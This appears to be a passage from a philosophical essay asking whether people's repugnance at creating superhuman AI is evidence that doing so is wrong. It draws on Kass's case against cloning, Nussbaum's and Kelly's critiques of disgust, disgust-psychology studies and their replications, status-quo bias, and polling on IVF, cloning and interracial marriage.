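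Repugnance at superhuman AI might also be a response to the loss of being needed. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman discuss this loss in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2011), which argues against the hope of building machines that are both wiser and kinder than people. They describe two futures in which machines do all the hard parts of life. In one, people take up gardening, art and prayer. In the other, they lose the impulse to strive and only consume, like the humans in the film *WALL-E*. Keiper and Schulman think both pictures leave out something essential, because people have base wants as well as high aspirations and need virtue to live with both.

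Unlike most warnings, this one still applies when the machine is safe and useful. A surgeon whose patients all prefer the machine has lost something even if every patient recovers, and the better the machine is, the more surgeons will be in her position. Someone could still weigh that loss against the recoveries, so it may not make creating the machine wrong in itself. People also exaggerate how far being needed depends on being the best. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and people still play chess and watch human champions. Nobody needed Kasparov as a patient needs a surgeon, but a small girl does need her own father, and she would not exchange him for a more competent one.

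Keiper and Schulman also worry about liberty. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might need an "AI Nanny", a machine that would know better than people what was good for them. Keiper and Schulman say that even if such a machine left people free, it could not understand why anyone wanted freedom unless it had longings of its own. Whether or not they are right, a person might reasonably want to make her own mistakes. But she could object to the nanny for that reason without objecting to a superhuman mind that only answered questions.

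The unease might instead express a conviction that people should not make their own successor. Kingsnorth warns readers that they may be helping to construct their "own replacement". Keiper and Schulman ask what it means that some people want so badly to create beings better than themselves. Parents also hope that their children will be less flawed than they are, but Keiper and Schulman find the wish for superior machines both more selfish and more self-loathing. They say that people with this wish think they deserve every delight but are too terrible to achieve it on their own.

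Of these objections, this one is the closest to a claim that creating superhuman AI is wrong in itself, because the alleged fault lies in the wish to create it rather than in the results. As a claim about motives, it is unfair to many of the people involved, since a researcher who wants a treatment for her son's leukemia need not despise humanity. A defender can reply that an act may express contempt even if the people doing it feel none, as when a town council demolishes an old church to build a parking lot and its members are thinking only about traffic. But it's not clear that making something better than ourselves expresses contempt. Astronomers build telescopes that see farther than any eye, and nobody thinks this shows contempt for human eyesight. The objection needs to explain why a mind is different, and the most natural explanation is that a superior mind could take our place. A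 mind that could not do so, because people kept control of it, would not be a successor.

Kass also treats accepting what life has given us as a good, and charges people who refuse to do so with hubris. This charge applies to AI in a general way, but it applies equally to much of medicine.

### Where cloning and superhuman AI differ

People have long experience of birth, parents and twins, so their feelings about cloning at least concern familiar things. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse has seen many patients get worse, but nobody who senses that superhuman AI is wrong has lived with a superhuman mind. Someone who defends repugnance as evidence can point to more general experience. People know what it is like to live under someone stronger, to lose a trade to a machine, or to be a child among adults who make all the decisions. This experience is relevant, but people mostly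 learn from it to fear or resent superior power. It is harder to see how they could learn from it that creating a superior mind would be wrong even if it did no harm.

Experts have no such experience either. Kass, then a young researcher, first entered a public dispute over human cloning in 1967, in response to Lederberg's enthusiasm for it. He wrote that programming human reproduction would "dehumanize" man. Nine years later, Lederberg reviewed Weizenbaum's book and wrote that he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous. He said speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Phones now take dictation routinely, and most of their owners seem untroubled. Either Weizenbaum was too pessimistic or people have become used to something they should have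 refused, and his original unease does not help us tell which.

A cloned child would have a body, whereas a superhuman AI would probably run in a data center, which looks much like a warehouse and contains nothing disgusting. People also recoil from things without bodies, such as treachery, as a defender of the argument will point out, but research on moral disgust suggests that such reactions usually behave like anger. Weizenbaum and Miyazaki fit this pattern, since Weizenbaum spoke of disgust with an animal's brain in view and Miyazaki with a crawling figure in view. Kingsnorth gives the machine a body himself, calling the internet its nervous system and the present upheaval its "birth pangs", and saying that its body is "coalescing in the cobalt and the silicon". He asks readers to consider that this might not be a metaphor. For anyone who thinks it is one, the horror may well come from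 the metaphor and not from AI.

Even if the comparison with disgust fails, the unease would still have some value as evidence. People's anger at companies that endanger them without asking may be entirely justified, but it would be evidence that the companies are wronging them, not that no one should ever create a superhuman mind.

A wider difficulty is that unease about superhuman AI may really be about something else. Nobody has met a superhuman AI, so people picture one by drawing on companies they distrust, chatbots they have used and films they have seen. Kingsnorth says that the transcript of a journalist's conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, left him with an overwhelming impression of a being struggling to be born. Sydney, which was odd but not superhuman, had said that it wanted to be alive and added a grinning devil emoji. Cleveland Review of Books' *What Moloch Wants*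 complains that Kingsnorth never considers that some of his revulsion at the modern world "might be his problem, not the world's". In *Against the Machine*, he traces the trouble back to the First Industrial Revolution. A man who objects to the whole of industrial society will naturally object to AI too, so his objection is weak evidence about AI in particular.

If existing companies and chatbots would be enough to make most people uneasy, that unease is weak evidence about whether creating superhuman minds is wrong. Kass's argument about cloning has the same problem, though he does not seem to notice it. He explains that cloning is not like photocopying and that there is "no immediate worry" of mass production. Shortly afterwards, he lists mass production first among the things people find repellent about cloning. So part of the repugnance he wanted to trust was a reaction to something he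 had just said was not about to happen.

The defender's best answer is that a feeling about one thing can be evidence about another. Someone who dislikes hearing a chatbot claim to love its user may be reacting to a machine taking the place of a person, and a superhuman AI could do that far more thoroughly. We could test this by asking whether she would still be uncomfortable if a trusted public institution ran the chatbot and it never pretended to be human. If so, her discomfort would be a better guide to superhuman AI. If not, she has learned that she minds being deceived or sold something, and she can object to that in the chatbots she already uses.

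## The reply that disgust tracks prejudice

Jews and mixed-race couples once disgusted many people. Nussbaum thinks this is what disgust usually produces when people direct it at one another, and she explains why in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), which contains her reply to Kass. A defender of Kass could instead treat these cases as lapses, since every human faculty sometimes fails.

### From bodily waste to groups of people

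Nussbaum starts from the psychologist Paul Rozin's work. In one of his experiments, people sniffed two vials of the same substance after he told them that one held cheese and the other feces. Those who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it, while those who thought it was feces found it repellent. So disgust depends on what people think a thing is. It also differs from a sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they refuse a sterilized cockroach, and many won't swallow one even inside a plastic capsule that would pass through them unopened.

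Nussbaum concludes that disgust is a refusal to be contaminated by reminders that we are animals who will die and rot. Feces, corpses and most bodily fluids are such reminders, but tears are not, presumably because people think of weeping as uniquely human. In her later book *From Disgust to Humanity* (2010; passage reprinted in First Things' *Two kinds of disgust*), she distinguishes disgust at these "primary objects" from projective disgust, which people transfer from waste and decay to a group of people or a practice.

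According to Rozin, disgust spreads by contact and by resemblance, much as magic is supposed to. People refuse soup from a sterile bedpan and fudge in the shape of dog feces, even when they know it is fudge. Children show no real disgust until about age four, but by seven or eight they use folded paper "cootie catchers" to pretend to pick bugs off a disliked child.

Adults do something similar to whole groups. In Nussbaum's account, a dominant group uses a lower one as a "buffer zone" between itself and its own animality. The Indian castes once called untouchable cleaned latrines, so they did handle the waste that other people associated them with. Men in many societies have treated women's bodies as polluted because of birth and menstruation. Nussbaum thinks many men find gay men disgusting because of the thought of being penetrated themselves. Jews had no special connection with waste,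 so anti-Semites invented one. They wrote of a Jewish smell and of diseased Jewish skin, and Hitler compared the Jew to a maggot in a rotting body. Nussbaum argues that the wish to put down a successful group came first, and that people taught one another to be disgusted by Jews for that purpose.

The example of disgust toward Jews is the most damaging one for Kass. He trusts repugnance at cloning partly because people feel it immediately and without argument. But German fairy tales of the period showed Jews as disgusting animals, and a child who grew up with those stories would have felt disgust toward Jews in the same way. So a feeling that comes immediately and without argument can still have been taught.

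Nussbaum's deeper explanation, that people project disgust because they wish not to be mortal animals, is harder to test, but she doesn't need it against Kass. If people can learn to be disgusted by an innocent group, it matters little whether they learned it from fear of death or from other people.

Nussbaum also denies that disgust should have any authority over what the law forbids. Indignation concerns a harm, and other people can check whether the harm happened, who caused it and how serious it was, whereas disgust gives them nothing to check. Someone who finds bats revolting can describe their wet mouths and rodentlike bodies to a friend who likes them, but if the friend isn't disgusted by those either, there is nothing more to say. Her example is the campaign for Amendment 2, a 1992 Colorado measure against legal protection for gay people. Its supporters handed out pamphlets claiming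 that gay men ate feces and drank human blood. But in court they talked about "special rights" and dangers to society, and their opponents had to bring out the appeals to disgust in cross-examination.

She makes an exception for nuisances, such as a neighbor's stench or the overflowing toilets in a Massachusetts prison, because disgust then injures the people present. Otherwise she wants citizens to rely on a "politics of humanity", as Smallwood calls it in *Back Talk*, an interview with her for *The Nation*. In this politics, people imagine others as persons like themselves who have their own ends.

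This is a strong argument about law, because a legislature that puts people in prison owes them a reason they could in principle accept. It is weaker as an argument about evidence. A woman may be right to distrust her sister's fiancé though she couldn't persuade a court, or even her sister, that anything is wrong with him.

### A detector with many false alarms

The philosopher Daniel Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. *Disgust, Racism and the Moral-Conventional Distinction* (Kelly 2015) summarizes the argument of his book *Yuck!* (2011). Other animals have one mechanism that monitors what they eat and another that keeps them away from sources of infection. Kelly thinks the two merged into a single emotion in our ancestors. Disgust gets its gaping, nauseated face from the first and its sensitivity to contamination from the second. People also tend to catch disgust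 from one another's faces, so a child can quickly learn what to avoid without tasting it.

Disgust is strong, contagious and easy to attach to new objects, which makes it useful for enforcing rules. Kelly argues that as human groups grew more complicated, disgust also came to enforce social norms and the boundaries between tribes. People came to find some forbidden acts disgusting as well as wrong, and sometimes felt disgust toward the people who did them or toward outsiders who ate strange food.

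Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Yuck* describes how this history bears on whether to trust disgust. Our ancestors did better with easily triggered disgust, because a false alarm usually did them less harm than an infection. Suppose that eating a bad mushroom does a hundred times as much harm as throwing away a good one. It then makes sense to throw away any mushroom with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. Most of the mushrooms a forager throws away under this rule may be good, so her refusal is weak evidence that a particular mushroom is bad.

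Moral disgust also varies with upbringing. If it attaches to whatever norms a society already has, a person's disgust may reflect only where she grew up. Kelly concludes that finding a behavior disgusting is never in itself a good reason to think it wrong.

"Never" seems too strong. If a girl's elders are right about most moral questions and she learns her disgust from them, her disgust will usually be right too. But it will be right only because they were, so it adds no independent evidence. If ten people repeat a story they all read in the same newspaper, we still have one report. This is a serious difficulty for Kass, whose argument requires repugnance to be more reliable than a culture he considers corrupt. On Kelly's account, disgust is one of the things a culture can most easily shape.

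Kelly's account is less complete about how disgust attaches to a norm. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who otherwise finds his skepticism persuasive, points out that abnormality alone can't be enough, since an eclipse is abnormal but disgusts nobody. This gap matters for AI because no society has had long to form a norm about superhuman minds. People who find the idea of them repugnant may be drawing on an older norm, such as one against playing God, or copying other people's reactions. They may also be responding to something that Kelly's account leaves out.

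### Easily disgusted people and their opinions

If Nussbaum and Kelly are right, people who are easily disgusted should tend to think worse of groups that are common targets of disgust. *Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Intuitive Disapproval of Gays* (Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) tested this indirectly, using an earlier finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad. In the study, 44 students at the University of California, Irvine read about a director who knew his music video would encourage French kissing in public, although that was not his main aim. Half the students read that gay men would do the kissing, and the other half read only that couples would.

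On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the encouragement as more intentional when it concerned gay men (4.36) than when it concerned couples (2.91). Among students who read about gay men, the more easily disgusted rated it as much more intentional (a standardized coefficient of 0.79), but there was no such link among those who read about couples. Hardly any of this showed in the students' open answers. Of those asked about gay men, 73% saw nothing wrong with their kissing in public, compared with 55% of those asked about couples. Inbar and colleagues concluded that easily disgusted students had an intuition against gay people that they overrode when asked directly.

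Each story had only 22 readers, however, and *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) did not reproduce the result with 7,117 people. The average ratings were almost equal, at 3.48 for gay men and 3.51 for couples. Easily disgusted people were slightly more likely to call the encouragement intentional in both cases, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.07. The study also asked whether the director had done wrong. Disgust sensitivity predicted a "yes" about as well for couples (0.22) as for gay men (0.27), which suggests that easily disgusted people disapprove of public French kissing in general.

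Other evidence for a link between disgust and attitudes to gay people is better. In a second experiment, Inbar and colleagues had 82 Cornell students quickly sort words and pictures, and the more easily disgusted students associated gay people more readily with unpleasant words. The replication project did not retest this result. Medical Xpress (2009) reports a survey of 91 Cornell students that found easily disgusted students were more likely to oppose gay marriage and abortion, but no more likely to hold particular views on gun control, labor unions or affirmative action. Kiss, Morrison and Morrison combined 17 studies with 7,322 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Disgust and Prejudice* and found a moderate to large link between disgust sensitivity and prejudice against gay men. The link was small in a later survey of 11,200 heterosexual adults in 31 countries,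 according to PsyPost's *Large study indicates disgust sensitivity is linked to prejudice*. The link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It is much less clear why the link exists. Disgust may make people prejudiced, but other explanations are possible. As Landy and Goodwin (2015) point out in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, we often meet disgusting things because someone has broken a rule, for instance by not washing or by leaving a dog's mess on the sidewalk. People who judge others harshly may notice such things more, and so feel disgust more often. The link may also not be specific to disgust. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, report that sensitivity to many different feelings predicts extreme judgments on many subjects. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust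 sensitivity and moral condemnation across 72,443 people. On the usual interpretation, differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5% of the differences in how harshly people judge.

These studies count against disgust only if the opinions are mistaken, and Nussbaum suspects that Kass would not agree that disapproval of homosexuality is a mistake. Interracial marriage is a better test, because hardly anyone now defends the view that it is wrong. In Gallup's polls, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958. Approval passed half in the 1990s and reached 94% in 2021. Disapproval isn't the same as disgust, and some people in 1958 may have disapproved because of how neighbors would treat the couple. Still, a great many people did feel disgust, and nearly the whole country disapproved of something that was not wrong.

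This case shows that a near-universal reaction can be mistaken, but not how often. Nussbaum collects repugnances that were mistaken, and Kass collects ones that were right, such as horror at murder and cannibalism. Neither picked cases at random, so we can't estimate an error rate from their lists. Given the marriage polls, though, we can't be confident that widespread repugnance is rare when nothing is wrong.

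### What a dirty desk does to moral judgment

Many critics of repugnance have also relied on the claim that incidental disgust, meaning disgust from an irrelevant source, makes people condemn things they would otherwise tolerate. In a well-known set of experiments from 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues found that people at a filthy desk made harsher moral judgments than people at a clean one. The other experiments used a bad smell, a disgusting memory and a film clip.

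Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2011) warned early on, in *On disgust and moral judgment*, that researchers were conflating three claims. Immoral acts may cause disgust, disgust may make people judge acts they already think wrong more harshly, or disgust may make innocent acts seem wrong. They considered the third claim the most interesting and the least supported by evidence.

Landy and Goodwin gathered all 50 experiments they could find, published and unpublished, in which researchers had induced disgust before or during a moral judgment. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation, which would put a typical disgusted participant at about the 54th percentile of participants who weren't disgusted. This estimate was probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for that, the effect disappeared (−0.01).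 They also thought that flaws in many of the experiments had inflated the original figure.

Later work mostly supports them. Because the effect had seemed strongest for tastes and smells, a group of laboratories repeated a 2011 experiment in which people who drank something bitter made harsher moral judgments. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* reports little or no support for the original result. Some analyses found harsher judgments after the bitter drink than after a neutral one, but not harsher than after a sweet one, so the difference is hard to attribute to disgust. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes two experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, in which disgust made neither innocent nor wrong acts seem worse. The philosopher Joshua May had already argued that incidental disgust at most sometimes makes some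 people judge some cases slightly more harshly, and that there is little evidence that it turns approval into condemnation.

People seem to be fairly good at keeping unrelated disgust, such as disgust at a garbage can, out of their moral judgments. Critics who want to debunk someone's horror at cloning therefore need a better explanation for it than an upset stomach.

The same results do not help Kass, whose argument depends on people learning something from disgust. If disgust hardly influences what people judge to be wrong, they must reach those judgments in some other way. Most likely, they first judge an act to be wrong and then feel disgusted as a result, if they feel disgust at all. In that case, once we know that a woman thinks cloning is wrong, her disgust is no further evidence that she is right. She would feel it whether or not she was right, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

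Some evidence supports that order. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". They were also more likely to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift to take home. But *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) treats it as unresolved whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or only leads people to use the word.

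Both sides can also object that the experiments tested the wrong kind of disgust. The experiments studied disgust caused by a person's surroundings, such as a dirty desk or a bad smell, but Kass was writing about disgust at the act itself. A person might sensibly ignore the first kind and trust the second. Nussbaum can likewise reply that anti-Semites' disgust did not depend on their surroundings. Disgust at the act itself is much harder to study, because an experimenter who makes an act more disgusting usually changes the act as well. The laboratory record therefore removes one easy argument against repugnance but does little to settle the larger dispute.

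### Cruelty, corruption and the other emotions

Disgust can target the guilty as well as the innocent. People say that torturers and crooked politicians disgust them, and Nussbaum takes such cases seriously. She says that she is deeply moved by the "cry of disgust" at society's shallowness in Mahler's Second Symphony, and that she imagines moving to Finland when American politics becomes too vile. But she still mistrusts the feeling because, she argues, an angry citizen wants to put something right, whereas a disgusted one wants to get away or get the offender out of sight. She thinks Americans should not feel disgust even at terrorists, because it could easily spread to all Muslims.

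Nussbaum's advice about what to do with disgust is good, but it doesn't show that the disgust is mistaken. A woman who is so revolted by a corrupt senator that she moves to Helsinki may be a poor citizen, but her disgust at the senator isn't mistaken. Kass's claim is about evidence, so Nussbaum would have to show that the disgust itself is wrong, not just that people act badly on it.

A better answer for her is that corruption, like most of Kass's own examples, has victims who show that it is wrong. The question is what we can learn from disgust when there is no such victim. The philosopher Alexandra Plakias has suggested that moral disgust detects bad behavior that is likely to spread, much as ordinary disgust detects infection. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer replies that some bad behavior, such as using office supplies at home or passing on secrets, spreads easily but disgusts hardly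 anyone. Horrific murders disgust nearly everyone, though few people would imitate them.

Fischer also reports a more general defense. Critics say that disgust makes mistakes, has served terrible causes, evolved for other purposes and varies between cultures. Its defenders answer that all this is true of other emotions as well. They conclude that these faults either discredit every emotion or show only that disgust sometimes misleads us, in which case we may still trust it most of the time.

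The comparison with other emotions is fair up to a point. Lynch mobs were angry as well as disgusted. Compassion misleads people too, as when a photograph of one trapped child draws more donations than a famine. Nussbaum admits that anger can be foolish. She cites Seneca, who was annoyed with himself for resenting a poor seat at dinner, and she notes that we often fail to get angry at wrongs done to people far away.

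But anger usually changes when people learn new facts, whereas disgust can persist, as it does with the sterilized cockroach. This persistence is a better reason to distrust disgust than its bad record is, because people can correct a mistaken emotion if it responds to facts.

Even so, disgust that persists after the danger has gone is not always a mistake. If an act is wrong in itself, proof that it is safe shouldn't change how anyone feels about it. A daughter who learned that a surgeon could practice on her father's corpse without any risk to public health might still be horrified, and she wouldn't be making the cockroach mistake. Someone who is still disgusted may be ignoring the facts, or she may be objecting to something other than danger. To find out which, we have to ask what else she objects to, and whether she would change her mind if that were gone too.

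### Whether unease about AI could be prejudice

Much of the reply's moral force comes from the people harmed by prejudiced disgust, such as the mixed-race couples who repelled white Americans. Opposing the creation of superhuman AI does not treat any existing group of people as filth, and a ban would not take away anyone's right to marry or to sit at a lunch counter. A ban might do some people great harm by delaying a cure for their disease, but that harm would not come from contempt for them.

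Disgust at a machine could still spread to people. Nussbaum's complaint that disgust does not stay fixed on an act would apply to anyone who went from calling superhuman AI an abomination to treating its engineers as vermin. But engineers, unlike members of a caste, can leave the group by changing jobs. People can also think the engineers are doing something terrible without finding them revolting.

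Nussbaum's explanation of disgust also fits this case badly. Machines do not bleed, excrete or rot, so they are unlikely to remind us that we are animals. The German officers she describes, who loathed Jews and women as soft and slimy, admired metal and machinery. She quotes the novelist Ernst Jünger praising "figures of steel" as a new race, and reads this as a wish to escape being human. If such a wish plays any part in the debate about AI, it is more likely to attract people to superhuman machines than to repel them, especially people who hope to leave their mortal bodies behind. That doesn't make the hope wicked, but anyone who uses Nussbaum's theory to explain away unease about superhuman machines should also apply it to enthusiasm for them.

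Kelly's theory fits somewhat better. If disgust helps people guard the boundary of their own group, a powerful nonhuman newcomer might trigger disgust whether or not creating it was wrong. His point about false alarms applies too, though wrongly rejecting superhuman AI could do far more harm than wrongly rejecting an edible mushroom. People inherited easily triggered disgust from foragers and have no reason to expect its sensitivity to suit this decision. It could be too sensitive or not sensitive enough, since no forager ever faced a risk to the whole species.

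The charge of prejudice becomes much more serious if artificial minds could have moral status, that is, if what happened to them would matter for their own sake. If a superhuman AI could suffer and had hopes for its future, a man who recoiled from it simply because it was made of silicon would be making the same kind of mistake as one who recoils from a mixed-race couple because of their skin color. Its superior abilities would not protect it from prejudice, since people often both despise and fear the same group. Nussbaum, for example, traces disgust at Jews partly to their success. The prejudice might also be unusually hard to correct. A mixed-race couple could invite their neighbors to dinner and get to know them, but many people who heard an AI say it was suffering would be unsure whether it could suffer.

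Opponents of superhuman AI can reasonably reply that declining to create someone is different from mistreating them. A couple who decide against a third child have not wronged the child they didn't have, and opposing the creation of a superhuman mind before any exists doesn't wrong that mind either. The opposition may even come from concern for such minds. If we don't know whether an AI could suffer, and we expect companies to own it, copy it and switch it off as they please, we have a reason not to make it. The people most tempted to deny that a useful AI had feelings would probably be those profiting from its work, just as slave owners had more to gain from denying their slaves' humanity than people who wanted no slavery in their country.

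This reply works less well for someone who objects that the thing itself would be vile. Many opponents of interracial marriage said they were only trying to prevent something, but they wanted to prevent it out of contempt for people who already existed. With AI there is nobody yet to despise, so the contempt would do harm only if someone later built the machine anyway. Cloning raised the same problem. A girl born by cloning would have lived among people who had heard her existence called an abomination, and this could have hurt her even if the critics meant only the procedure.

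Nussbaum's remedy for prejudice is to imagine the other person's life. It works well for a gay couple, who have plans and feelings that their neighbors have failed to notice. It is less reliable for machines, because people easily imagine minds in them. Weizenbaum's ELIZA had no inner life, but people confided in it. So sympathy could lead us to see a person in a machine without an inner life. Disgust could also mislead us, by making us overlook a person in a machine that has one, so neither feeling is much use for telling which kind of machine we are dealing with.

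The possibility of prejudice should therefore lower our confidence more in unease that depends on how a superhuman mind seems to us than in unease that doesn't. If a woman would object to such a mind only while it seemed alien or ugly to her, her reaction is weak evidence that creating it is wrong, because she would probably react the same way to something harmless. But if she objects that people have no business making a mind they intend to own, her objection would apply equally to a machine with a beautiful voice and perfect manners, and calling it prejudice would not answer it.

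## The reply that unease is attachment to the familiar

People can recoil from something just because it is new, without despising anybody. On this view, the horror at cloning in 1997 and the unease about superhuman AI today are ordinary reactions to new technology, which alarms people at first and bores them later. The science writer Ronald Bailey calls this the "yuck-to-yippee arc" in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. One of his examples is artificial insemination. In 1958 the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to make using a donor's sperm a crime. By 1976 as many as 500,000 children in the United States had been born through the practice.

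If unease about superhuman AI is attachment to the familiar, people would feel it whether or not creating such AI was wrong, so their unease would be almost no evidence either way. Kass denied that novelty explained the repugnance at cloning but offered no evidence, though some has accumulated since. If the reply is right, past repugnances should have faded as people got used to what repelled them, and unease about AI should be falling as more people use it.

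### Preferring what is already there

Psychologists have good evidence that people favor whatever they happen to have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which students who filled out a questionnaire were randomly given either a mug or a large chocolate bar. About half of them should have wanted to swap, but about 90% kept what they had. In another study, researchers asked two groups of Californians to choose among six combinations of price and reliability for their electricity. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60% chose to keep it and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. The other group preferred its own service just as strongly, and only 6% of them chose the more reliable one.

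Bostrom and Ord admit that a person can like her own mug without making a mistake. She does make one if she concludes that her mug is therefore the better one. Status-quo attachment, the preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one, can lead to the same mistake. A man may be fond of a world in which nothing is cleverer than a human being, and perhaps other people should take his fondness into account, but it is poor evidence that a different world would be worse.

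Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a check for this mistake. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence considers whether it would also be bad to lower it. If she thinks so, she needs to explain why the present level is best, such as the disruption or risk that changing it would involve. Someone who opposes more capable AI can ask herself whether she would like today's AI to be less capable, and she may well say yes. But the test is less conclusive about very large changes. It also concerns only consequences, so it cannot show whether making superhuman minds is wrong in itself.

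### Repugnances that faded

Bailey's main example, and an awkward one for Kass, is in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Kass (1979) recalls examining the new methods of making babies in 1972 and concluding that it would be foolish to acquire and use them. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 60% favored IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

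Approval has grown since. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF for infertile married couples in Australia rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In Gallup's May 2024 poll, *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong.

Most Americans accepted IVF too quickly to have done so by getting used to it, so the case supports the reply less well than it seems to. When Gallup polled them, the world's only known test-tube baby was less than two weeks old. Doctors had disagreed before the birth about whether IVF could produce a normal baby, and now everyone could see one. If people had been afraid of deformed children, they had just learned that their fear was exaggerated, which is different from ceasing to notice something.

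The polls also asked different things. In 1969, a person could think IVF was against God's will and still not want to stop others from trying it. In its 1978 question, Gallup reminded people that IVF would let infertile couples have children, which probably raised support. So we don't know how large the change was, or how much of it happened before the birth.

Americans are still almost evenly divided over destroying the unused embryos that IVF commonly leaves. In the 2024 poll, 49% thought it acceptable and 43% thought it wrong. The worry about a possible victim remains, although the sense that IVF was unnatural has mostly gone. Anyone who thinks that people simply get used to things has to explain why they got used to IVF itself so much more easily than to the destruction of embryos.

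Heart transplants are a less clear example than IVF. *Behind the drama of the world's first heart transplant* (Debut, 2017) reports that the surgeon Christiaan Barnard received hate mail and outspoken criticism after he performed the operation in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. A nurse on his team remembers that they had not expected "such an outcry". But he also received great acclaim. The Conversation's *Chimps, racism and the definition of death* describes him as an instant worldwide celebrity, mentioned alongside Neil Armstrong, although his patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for only 18 days. The hate mail shows that the operation appalled some people, but not how many, and a surgeon that famous would probably have received some anyway.

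Surgeons soon stopped doing the operation because their patients died early, not out of revulsion. The Houston surgeon Denton Cooley, in *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*, recalls that his team had performed 15 or 20 transplants before it became clear that the patients were not living long. The longest survivor lived two years. His group and others then declared a moratorium, and transplants became routine only after better drugs had made survival much more likely. Someone who felt in 1967 that transplants were premature would have been right for more than a decade, so it is hard to say whether the feeling was a false alarm.

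Alvin Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) collects transactions that people have wanted to forbid others from making, even when both sides were willing, including life insurance. In the early 1800s many people thought it repugnant to put a price on a life and bet on the date of a death. Hardly anyone now thinks worse of a father who insures his life for his children's sake, so the repugnance seems to have been a mistake.

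But the life insurance that people came to accept differed somewhat from what had repelled them, because lawmakers restricted who could benefit from a policy. In 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. of the US Supreme Court explained that someone who insures a stranger's life has a "sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". Roth notes that insurance on small children still raises questions about motives, and that critics object to investors who buy up the policies of dying people. Some of the original repugnance therefore survives in cases where somebody would profit from an early death. That repugnance helped to produce a sensible law, so it was not simply a false alarm, even if most people who felt it wanted to ban life insurance altogether.

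### Repugnances that lasted

Americans' opinion of human cloning has hardly changed since 2001. Gallup (2026) has asked about it almost every May since that year, when 7% called it morally acceptable and 88% called it morally wrong. Acceptance rose to 16% in 2018 but had fallen back to 9% by May 2026, when 86% called cloning wrong. According to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, cloning humans and having an extramarital affair have usually been the least acceptable items on the list.

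These figures are better evidence for Kass's claim about novelty than anything in his essay. Americans have had a generation to get over the surprise of Dolly and are still about as opposed to cloning people as they were at first. His fear that films and jokes had made the public more accepting of cloning now looks exaggerated.

Gallup's results on particular uses of cloning also support him. 59% of people favored cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, but 8% favored cloning meant to result in the birth of a human being. Both uses were unfamiliar, so the difference came from what the cloning was for rather than from unfamiliarity.

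Bailey predicts that most people will accept human clones once a healthy one is born. He may be right, because nobody has yet had the chance to get used to a human clone, and the favorable poll on IVF came only after Louise Brown's birth. The Gallup series shows that the repugnance has persisted through decades of discussion, but not whether it would persist if people met a clone.

Animal cloning is a somewhat better test, since scientists have cloned many animals. In 2001, 31% of Americans thought cloning animals was acceptable. The figure reached 40% in 2018 but fell to 27% in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded. But few Americans have knowingly encountered a cloned animal, and the latest drop may have little to do with cloning, since acceptance of birth control and gambling, both long familiar, also reached record lows in 2026.

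Roth's other examples are further evidence against newness as the main cause. Horse meat is an ancient food, but in 1998 Californians voted by 60% to 40% to stop restaurants from selling it. Many places have banned dwarf tossing, in which bar customers pay to throw a small person, and the UN Human Rights Committee upheld the French ban against a dwarf who said he had lost his job because of it. Wife carrying, in which men run an obstacle course with a woman on their backs, has a world championship. Most people grew up with neither sport, but only dwarf tossing horrifies people.

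Repugnance has also grown toward practices that people were used to. Americans once bought and sold slaves openly, and many Europeans paid for their passage across the Atlantic by becoming indentured servants. Both are now so repugnant that a person may not even sell herself into servitude. If familiarity reliably calmed people, slavery would have become less shocking with every generation that grew up with it.

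In the record, then, some repugnances fade quickly, others fade into narrower worries, some hardly change for decades, and some appear late, so people don't always recoil from new things and then get over it. Novelty probably contributes to many of these repugnances, but a critic who claims that a particular one exists only because its object is new needs evidence about that case.

### Whether fading shows that a feeling was mistaken

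Kass also answers that people can get used to bad things. "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder," he writes.

He also made this point when the federal Ethics Advisory Board asked him about IVF research. In a paper printed in the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), he reported that his intuitions were still negative on balance, "though less intensely so". He could not decide whether to welcome the change. Perhaps he understood the matter better after years of thought, or perhaps familiarity had made him callous.

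Kass was right that he couldn't settle the question by examining his own feelings, because understanding and callousness may feel the same. A nurse who no longer feels faint at the sight of blood is better off, but a prison guard who no longer minds beating people has lost a reaction he needed. Since neither feels the old discomfort, we have to look at how the patient and the prisoner are treated to tell the cases apart.

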